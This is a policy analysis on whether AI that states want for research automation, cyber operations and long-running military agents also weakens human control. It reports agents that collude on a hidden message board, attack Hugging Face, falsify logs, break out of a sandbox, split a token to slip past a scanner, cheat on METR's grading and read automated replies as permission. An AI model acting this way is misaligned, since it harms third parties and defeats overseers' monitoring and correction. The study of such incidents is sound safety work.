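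OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they can replace. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Only a tiny part of the agents' output was high-level planning.

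### Whether AI is speeding up progress

AI can do a lot of research work without making models improve much faster. In May 2026, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). In August, according to IFP, Epoch AI's independent tests still showed no recent speed-up.

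Researchers outside the companies have also found weaknesses that benchmarks can miss. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes work by Peter Kirgis and colleagues on CRUX, a Princeton-based project that gives agents long, messy tasks and examines how they carry them out. In the project's July study, agents tried to answer research questions from unpublished papers, and the original authors rejected the results. An earlier CRUX agent had built an iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store, so task length itself was not the obstacle. The study covered only two papers, too few to estimate how often agents fail, but it shows that an agent can finish an experiment without producing research that experts accept.

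Stronger evidence of acceleration came in November 2026 from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. Anthropic let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff over about eleven weeks. The researchers estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. They also concluded that Anthropic's public August risk report had understated the acceleration.

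*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi's commentary on METR's findings, gives a wide range for the acceleration, about 1.3 to 3 times, and says METR thinks most of it is probably due to AI. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. Outsiders therefore cannot check the evidence that matters most for predicting what comes next.

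METR's result may be consistent with the earlier public tests. According to thezvi, the acceleration becomes clear only when the data include unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally. This matters for a treaty because a state that judged its rival by public products could miss the start of rapid improvement.

None of this shows that the loop can sustain itself. A company may double its speed by giving its researchers good tools, then stop accelerating when it runs short of chips or good ideas. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, an American research centre on security and technology, warned in January 2026 that the evidence available in advance might not settle whether an extreme acceleration was coming. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from many small improvements, so AI could speed it up a great deal without having brilliant ideas. The rejected papers weaken that argument only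 a little, because agents with poor judgement can still run many useful experiments for people with good judgement.

### Whether governments want it

AI companies openly want to automate their research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2026 that AI might be one or two years from building its next generation autonomously. When OpenAI published its progress, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

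Most of the evidence about governments concerns advanced models in general rather than AI that does AI research. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions reports that Anthropic placed about six engineers with the US National Security Agency to help with offensive cyber operations. It also says the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. These actions suggest that the US government wants to use the best models and keep them from others, but they do not show that it wants AI to design the next ones.

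US export controls also suggest that denying China the ability to automate AI research is not Washington's overriding aim. The controls restrict China's access to advanced chips, which are the main physical input to automated research but have many other uses. Washington has also approved sales of some powerful chips to China, including Nvidia's H200.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill American legislators introduced in June 2026, would require companies to report on internal models that, unprompted, show they can materially speed up or automate AI research. The bill shows that some politicians take this capability seriously, but not that the state wants it. President Donald Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. A government could take that position because it prizes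 rapid progress, or simply because it doubts the danger.

The claim that states prize automated AI research therefore rests mainly on inference. States want better AI, and faster research would give it to them. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence is more direct evidence, but the commission only gives advice. The inference is strong for a government that expects companies to succeed and can use what they build, but weaker for one that fears a company more than a rival state. IFP warns that a laboratory with far better models than anyone else could gain dangerous economic or political power.

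### How strong the coupling is

Even before full automation, AI appears to bring an important gain in research speed, by METR's estimate, while people already see less of the work. Anthropic runs about 30,000 research and engineering agents at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action, and the system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. Only about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person. Many of the rest may be harmless, but people depend on the system to rank them correctly.

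AI agents can also be dangerous while people still direct the research. In a failure at OpenAI in July 2026, the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, even though people still set priorities and decided which models to train. This is good evidence that researchers can lose control of agents in a laboratory. It is weaker evidence against automated research itself, because the agents caused the damage without designing a successor.

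At this stage, safeguards can reduce the danger without ending the research. OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training system, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on Astra, which it thought might have critical cyber capabilities. The computing power it gave to models of that class fell by a further 59.2 per cent in the following week, but greater use of other models offset about 85 per cent of the reduction. The company therefore kept most of its research capacity, although work on its strongest model was delayed.

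IFP proposes something similar on a larger scale. Experts would set thresholds for the most dangerous kinds of automated research, and developers who reached one would have a reason to move people and chips to safety work or useful applications. IFP thinks this could still allow much faster progress than today, though it has not settled where the thresholds should be. OpenAI's experience suggests that the rules would also have to govern how developers use the freed computing power, since OpenAI quickly found other models to train with its own.

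As AI research nears full automation, its speed and its danger become much more closely linked. Slower, closely supervised research is safer partly because people can still interrupt it and understand the results, but a state gets the most speed by removing those interruptions. OpenAI says it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI", its term for recursive self-improvement that keeps to human intentions. Better automated safety research might eventually make that speed possible without the danger. Until then, a state that promised to keep people in charge of each generation of AI could keep much of what automation offers today, but it would give up the largest gains just as a rival might be about to obtain them.

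## Is the AI that states want for cyber operations the AI most likely to escape control?

Cyber autonomy is the ability to plan and carry out a whole network operation without a human directing each step. Automated research threatens control mostly by moving faster than people can check it. Cyber autonomy threatens control more directly, because developers rely on computer security to control their AI systems. They run a system in an isolated environment, limit what it can reach, record what it does and keep the means to shut it down. An intelligence service faces much the same obstacles in a foreign network, so an agent that can overcome them there may also be able to overcome its developer's controls.

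| What a state wants from an agent in a rival's network | What the same ability could do to the agent's own operators |
|---|---|
| Get in without login details or directions | Leave the isolated environment they run it in |
| Keep its access after defenders respond | Survive their attempts to shut it down |
| Stay unnoticed | Hide its actions from their monitors |
| Work around surprises without asking for help | Find a way out that they did not foresee |

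Secrecy gives the state another reason to give up some control over an agent. Defenders can more easily spot an agent that keeps reporting back, so a spy agency may prefer to let its agents work alone for long periods.

Still, a state wants an agent that attacks only the networks the state names, because one that strays could expose the operation or damage an ally. Such an agent would have the same skills as one that escapes, but it would follow its orders. How closely the two are linked depends on whether developers can make an agent with those skills stay within its limits.

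### How well AI can attack a network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures these skills partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

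The simulated company had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once given access. The model could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial systems. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, an improvement that a government testing only new releases would have missed.

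AISI also tracks how long a task can be before models stop completing it reliably. It gives each task the time a human expert would need, using timed experts for just over a third of the tasks and estimates for the rest. It then works out the length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which would multiply it by about 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

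The exact rate is uncertain. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the model's limits. AISI also restricts how much text a model may process on each task, which keeps results comparable but understates what the newest models can do. The safety research firm Lyptus Research used a similar method with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That doubling time is longer than AISI's latest estimate, but Lyptus also found that progress had accelerated.

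AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates a company doing sensitive research, with much stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. The figures below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

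| Model | Successful runs, out of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, and AISI had disabled their safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security team. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises on cyber defence, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he also said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a different set of tests, on which GPT-6 Astra did better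 than GPT-5.6 Sol but left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none of the hardest.

It is therefore unclear how far these models could get against a well-defended government network. But OpenAI's models went from never solving Zero Energy to always solving it from one generation to the next. Results on the ranges are good evidence that agents can get into networks and work around surprises. Staying unnoticed also matters greatly to an intelligence service, but the results are poor evidence that agents can do this, because neither range had people watching for intruders.

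### Do governments want autonomous hackers?

The most direct evidence is that Anthropic engineers have reportedly worked with the US National Security Agency. The US government's order cutting off foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models is weaker evidence, because it may have been more about other capabilities than hacking.

States wanted access to each other's networks long before AI agents could provide it. The US Defense Department's 2018 cyber strategy committed American forces to "defend forward", which means disrupting hostile activity at its source, even when there is no armed conflict. This requires skilled people, who are scarce. If an agent can take over a network for a few hundred dollars, an agency could attempt far more operations with the same staff. OpenAI warns companies to stop assuming that human attention limits a sophisticated operation, and removing that limit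 would appeal to governments too.

The evidence that states want AI skilled at cyber operations is thus fairly strong, but there is less evidence that they want it to act without approval. An operation in a rival's network can cause a diplomatic crisis, so a government may want an officer to approve each important step even if this slows the work. Neither the reports about the National Security Agency nor the 2018 strategy shows that the United States wants to remove that officer. That could change if agents that wait for approval start losing to agents that do not.

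### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an unreleased research model that it had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities.

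The test, called ExploitGym, gave each agent a piece of software with a specified flaw. The agent had to use only that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data known as a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since no model had solved 198 of them in any of OpenAI's internal attempts.

Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found traces of one another in a shared software service and turned the service into a message board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, gained control of parts of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

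OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents' main motive was to find out how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, and they hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how to fool the scorer. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

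The agents attacked another company because of a mistaken guess about a marking scheme. On this evidence, they were not trying to gain power or freedom, but their reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

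About 7 per cent of the agents whose records the investigators examined had falsified part of the record of their actions. The cases were small experiments, and the deception targeted the automated scorer rather than people. Still, a spy agency would want an AI that can falsify such records when it operates in someone else's network, and a developer would not want an AI doing so in its own.

OpenAI had several chances to step in. On 27 June a security alert led its staff to agents that were using an improvised message board, but they decided that the test did not need to stop. In early July the company found that agents had taken control of the shared service. It replaced the service and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents reached the public internet the next day. OpenAI did not connect them to the attack until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut out the last of them. Most of the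 agents on the board had stopped running on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why.

OpenAI could stop the tests and shut down the research model once it understood what had happened. The incident looks closer to a "deviation" than to "bounded" loss of control on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose. But the company failed to contain its agents for twelve days because it did not know what they were doing, so its ability to switch them off did little to help Hugging Face.

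The finding about motive may not be fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. That model had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Similar incidents

Anthropic disclosed later in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own cyber tests. A misconfiguration had left a test environment connected to the open internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

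AISI had its own accident between 25 and 28 July, while comparing two cyber ranges using seven models and 122 runs. It found 19 cases in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In its technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), AISI says that the targets were real people and organisations, but that the attempts failed and caused no known harm. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking. The instructions named several systems as off limits but, according to OpenAI, did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet.

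In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed both public and non-public files.

It is hard to calculate an escape rate from these cases because companies and governments run enormous numbers of agents, and the public hears mainly about the escapes that someone noticed. A controlled test can at least give every model the same opportunity to escape.

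### What happened when AISI simulated the opportunity

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI put the model in a simulated environment where it could attack targets outside its assigned task, again with the filters against hacking off. AISI looked in particular for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on.

GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI then explicitly listed the local systems that the model was allowed to attack. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally went after simulated targets on the internet, according to Help Net Security.

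GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. The automated reply was to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. No request was refused, so the result does not show whether a clear "no" would have stopped the attacks.

AISI's main reservation is that GPT-6 Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. If it treated the exercise as a game, it might be more careful with real companies. But the July incidents make that possibility less reassuring, because they had real victims.

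### Does the danger grow with the skill?

The case for a weak link between a model's hacking ability and its risk of escaping control is that people made avoidable mistakes. They gave agents impossible tasks, left test environments connected to the internet, wrote incomplete instructions and dismissed an early warning. Better engineering could prevent many of these mistakes without making the models worse at hacking.

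OpenAI has some evidence that safeguards would help. After the Hugging Face attack, it ran preliminary experiments in which agents had the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products. The results suggested that this could reduce their tendency to break into systems outside the task more than a hundredfold. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each of the runs OpenAI checked. A more capable model can also behave better in some settings. OpenAI's safety overview reports that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work.

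Even a hundredfold reduction in the proportion of agents that would break out may not be enough when a developer runs so many. Suppose safeguards cut that proportion from 2 per cent to 0.02 per cent. In a run of 30,000 agents, the expected number would fall from 600 to 6. Those six would have far fewer others to work with, but any one of them could still find a way out and share it.

In the simulation, by contrast, the model that was better at hacking also completed more unauthorised attacks. It may not have been more willing to attack, because the figures include only successful attacks. If both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had tried in 30 per cent of runs, for example, success rates of 21 and 97 per cent would produce almost exactly the results that AISI found. AISI says that GPT-6 Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole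 difference. Even if it did, hacking skill and loss of control would be strongly linked in one important sense, because an agent with a fixed tendency to stray does more damage as it becomes more skilled. Three models from one company are too few to establish how general the pattern is.

A state that wants an agent for offensive operations can rely less on safeguards. A company that tests agents in a closed laboratory can cut them off from the internet and block attacks on real targets. An intelligence service can do neither, because its agent must reach foreign networks and attack them. An offensive agent therefore normally operates with the disabled filters and open connections that made the accidents possible.

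The service could keep other safeguards, such as strict instructions about which networks to attack and a second model that checks each action. Checking would be harder than in a laboratory, because an authorised break-in may differ from an unauthorised one only in its target, and an agent deep inside a foreign network may lack the information to identify whose computer it has reached. It may also be out of contact with its operators at that point. On present evidence, the link between usefulness for cyber operations and risk of escape looks fairly weak for testing in isolation and considerably stronger for covert operations abroad.

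OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra's cyber capability as critical and treats misuse by malicious people and unauthorised action by the model as two dangers of that capability. A government that acquires such a model for its own hackers can accept the danger of misuse, since it is the user, but it still has to deal with the danger that the model will act without authorisation.

### What defenders would lose

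A ban on autonomous hacking would also limit defenders, who need to find the weak points in a network before an attacker does. The most realistic way to do that is to attack the network themselves. OpenAI plans to have its own agents continuously attack its research systems. The NCSC wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, which will be difficult without much automation.

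British officials have good reason both to fear powerful hacking agents and to want their own. The prime minister, who had seen the Zero Energy results before AISI published them, said on 30 November that it was time to draw a clear line to keep humans in control of AI, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. At the time, a major AI-assisted attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had kept millions of benefit claimants from using many of its online services for days, and the government had not said who was responsible. The NCSC, which has published advice on using AI to find vulnerabilities, is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

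If every signatory honoured a ban, each would need less protection from the others but would still face criminals and states that had not signed. In the earlier two-state example, the AI's remaining defensive benefit would add to its economic benefit. If this raised the total from 3 to 10, a joint ban would help both states only if the chance of an accident exceeded about 5.1 per cent, rather than 1.5 per cent.

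States could try to exempt defensive tools. But the red line the scientists drew in Beijing covers any system *able to* carry out seriously harmful attacks on its own, and a tool that can break into its owner's well-protected network would usually have that ability. If the treaty allowed such tools, a state could keep them for defence and later use them to attack a rival.

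## Does AI that works for days without supervision serve armed forces and weaken control at once?

Hacking is one use of long-horizon agency, the ability to pursue a goal through many steps over hours or days with little human direction. Another use is getting fuel to the right port.

### How an agent keeps going

Developers build a long-running agent by placing a model inside a program that repeatedly gives it information, carries out its commands and returns the results. Suppose an army tells such an agent to move a brigade's fuel to a new port. The agent has to plan steps such as counting stocks, finding tankers and choosing a route. It needs tools, such as access to the stock database and the booking system. It also needs a memory of its work and instructions, because the record of several days may be too long for the model to reread at every step. If a bridge closes, the agent has to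 recover by finding another route without stopping to ask. It may also delegate parts of the job to other agents.

The abilities that let an agent work for days can also weaken people's control over it. Its plan can include a step that nobody thought to forbid. It can forget a limit that an officer set two days earlier, or fail to pass that limit on to the agents it delegates work to. Recovery from setbacks is especially hard to make safe, because an agent that is good at finding a way around a closed bridge may also try to get around a security barrier.

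### What longer gaps between reviews bring

Suppose an officer spends eight hours a day reviewing the latest work of AI agents that run around the clock, and each review takes five minutes. The officer can do 96 reviews a day, which is enough to oversee four agents if each needs a review every hour, or 96 agents if each needs only one a day.

Longer gaps also leave more actions unreviewed. Suppose each agent takes 100 steps an hour and each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of being unauthorised. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one unauthorised step in *n* steps is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

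| Time since the last review | Steps | Chance of at least one unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100 | 9.5% |
| 10 hours | 1,000 | 63% |
| 24 hours | 2,400 | 91% |

An agent takes an average of 2.4 unauthorised actions a day, however often the officer checks. But if the officer checks only once a day, an early mistake can affect almost a full day's work before anyone sees it.

Unauthorised steps in a real run are unlikely to be independent of one another. Suppose one run in a hundred starts with a misunderstanding that makes 10 per cent of its steps unauthorised, and the other runs have no unauthorised steps. The average is still 0.1 per cent per step, but only about 1 per cent of thousand-step runs fail, each with about 100 unauthorised actions. The 63 per cent figure would then be far too high, and assuming independence would also understate the number of unauthorised actions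 in each failed run.

The risk may also grow during a run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. If the chance of an unauthorised action were 0.1 per cent at each of the first 500 steps and 0.3 per cent at each of the next 500, about 86.5 per cent of runs would contain at least one. No calculation of this kind covers a series of steps that are each acceptable but together achieve something the operator would have forbidden.

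### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known measure of long-horizon agency is the "time horizon" developed by METR, a non-profit. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR estimates it from a curve that predicts a model's success from the time people needed, a method similar to the one AISI uses for hacking tasks.

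METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that time horizons do not measure how long an agent can act alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may need only a few hours to finish a task that takes a person 12 hours.

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's staff urged people not to read too much into the figure, according to Understanding AI. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January would take a person eight hours or more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling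 mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, and that the results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices as fewer tasks remained that models could not do.

METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

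The models did much worse when the work required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. This matters to an army because a campaign plan, unlike code, cannot be tested automatically.

Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) noted in January that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. At that ratio, a 12-hour horizon for software would correspond to 7 to 18 minutes of screen-based work.

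A commander would rarely accept a supply plan that worked half the time. METR does not publish horizons at 99 per cent reliability, because measuring them would take many more tasks. For a rough estimate, suppose a model's horizon is 12 hours at 50 per cent reliability and a fifth of that at 80 per cent. If the odds of success fall as a fixed power of the task's length, its horizon at 99 per cent is only about three and a half minutes. Real models may not follow the curve that far, but an army could not leave a model alone for a week and trust the result just because its horizon at 50 per cent was a working week.

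### When the model cheats on the test

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

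| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these measurements robust. The model's disobedience made its capability hard to measure, because when a model cheats, the tester does not learn whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure may understate the model's skill, and counting it as a success may overstate it. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

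An army could have the same problem outside a test. If it told an agent to increase the share of vehicles fit for service, the agent might change the maintenance records, and the officer who read the results would see a success.

METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if future models seemed much better behaved, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

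### An agent that broke out to finish its work

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a clear example of a model getting past a restriction through persistence. It had asked an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, a task from a public contest. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, which the company uses for internal messaging, but the contest's instructions were to post to GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

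To follow the contest's instructions, the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and then posted its work publicly. Earlier models had given up at that point.

Because the model's instructions conflicted, this is not a simple case of disobedience. A model could mistake the contest's rules for part of its orders. But the sandbox barrier was a second sign that it should not publish, and the model treated it as a problem to solve. OpenAI could stop the model and quickly took the post down, but it could not take back the method, which competitors had already seen and which six successive record-setting entries cited.

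In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it contained an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. It told the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions better and added a monitor that tracks each whole session and can pause it for the user to inspect. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and said several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

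This is encouraging evidence that developers can make long-running agents safer without giving them up. However, it comes from the company itself, which gave no failure rates. The missed actions included attempts to enter other employees' computing environments without a good reason. That did little harm in a research company but would be more serious on a network that holds military secrets.

### What armed forces ask for

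In a strategy dated 9 January 2026, the US Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, set up seven leading AI projects. One, Agent Network, will develop agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Another project, Enterprise Agents, is for office work.

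Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He also told them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of AI not behaving as people intend. METR needs at least one to two weeks just to measure a model's time horizon, and OpenAI found its model's failures only once staff were using it. A 30-day target therefore leaves little time to discover how a new model behaves over long periods.

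The strategy shows strong demand for agents and speed, but "decision support" still leaves room for a person to decide. Another strategy, described by The Decoder, comes closer to demanding unsupervised work. It calls for agents that keep working on warships and with Marine Corps units when an enemy jams or cuts communications. Those agents need independence from distant headquarters, but the crew or unit beside them could still check what they do.

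China also wants to use AI in military command. In 2020 its leaders made "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and other advanced technologies, part of their plan to modernise the armed forces by 2035. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University have used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations autonomously, according to *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center. Such simulations let planners test more options in less time, but they are weak evidence that Chinese commanders would let an AI agent act on the results. China's official papers on military AI also stress control and the danger of miscalculation.

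War on the Rocks, a defence publication, lists decision support and command and control among the potentially transformative advantages of military AI. Commanders who want faster decisions have a reason to delegate to the AI, since waiting for staff to check every recommendation uses up some of the time it saved.

### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

The Department's dispute with Anthropic shows how the Department reacts when a supplier limits what it can delegate to AI. The Department wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. After talks broke down, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws in March 2026.

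The courts disagreed about the two designations. In August a judge in California ruled that one was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law in that case was broader and, in the majority's view, did not require hostile intent. The Department has stopped using Anthropic's products, and the company has challenged the September ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

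The Department gave up one of the leading models rather than accept those limits in a contract. This is good evidence that it wants to keep the legal option of fully autonomous weapons and does not want a company to decide whether it can use them. It does not show that the Department planned to have Claude select targets.

### Planning agents and weapons that select targets

Military AI agents can go out of control in very different ways. The Belfer Center defines lethal autonomous weapons as systems designed to identify, select and engage targets without real-time human supervision. Such a weapon might work alone for only a few minutes. Its operators lose control if it attacks an unintended target and they cannot call it back. People may die, but the weapon's fuel, range and ammunition limit how long it can continue.

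A logistics agent has no weapon, but it may work for days with access to accounts, databases and other agents. If it gets round its limits, it might corrupt records or enter systems it has no permission to use, as OpenAI's model tried to do. Unlike a missile, it can't run out of fuel, and its operators may not know that anything is wrong. Long-horizon agency therefore adds more danger to planning and logistics than to a missile that picks its own target.

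AI without a weapon can still contribute to a war. War on the Rocks reports that a false AI-generated intelligence report nearly led to war between the United States and China in spring 2026. The incident shows that a commander can keep the final decision and still depend on AI for the facts behind it. It was not loss of control, because the AI made an error and people remained in charge of the response.

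A project such as Agent Network could combine the two kinds of system. If one agent draws up a list of targets over several days and another directs the strikes, the second can act on a mistake in the list before anyone reviews it.

### Do commanders want predictable subordinates?

Armed forces depend on people carrying out orders, so they have their own reasons to avoid an agent that improvises. In the Anthropic case, the appeals court accepted as reasonable the Department's fear that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The court had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one government agency, although Anthropic later resolved such problems.

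In 2020 the Department also adopted a principle of "governability", which requires ways to deactivate an AI system. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* points out that an army that expects too much of a new technology can become overconfident or create new weaknesses in its own forces. On this view, commanders will limit what they delegate to AI even without a treaty, and they would lose little from a ban on unreliable agents.

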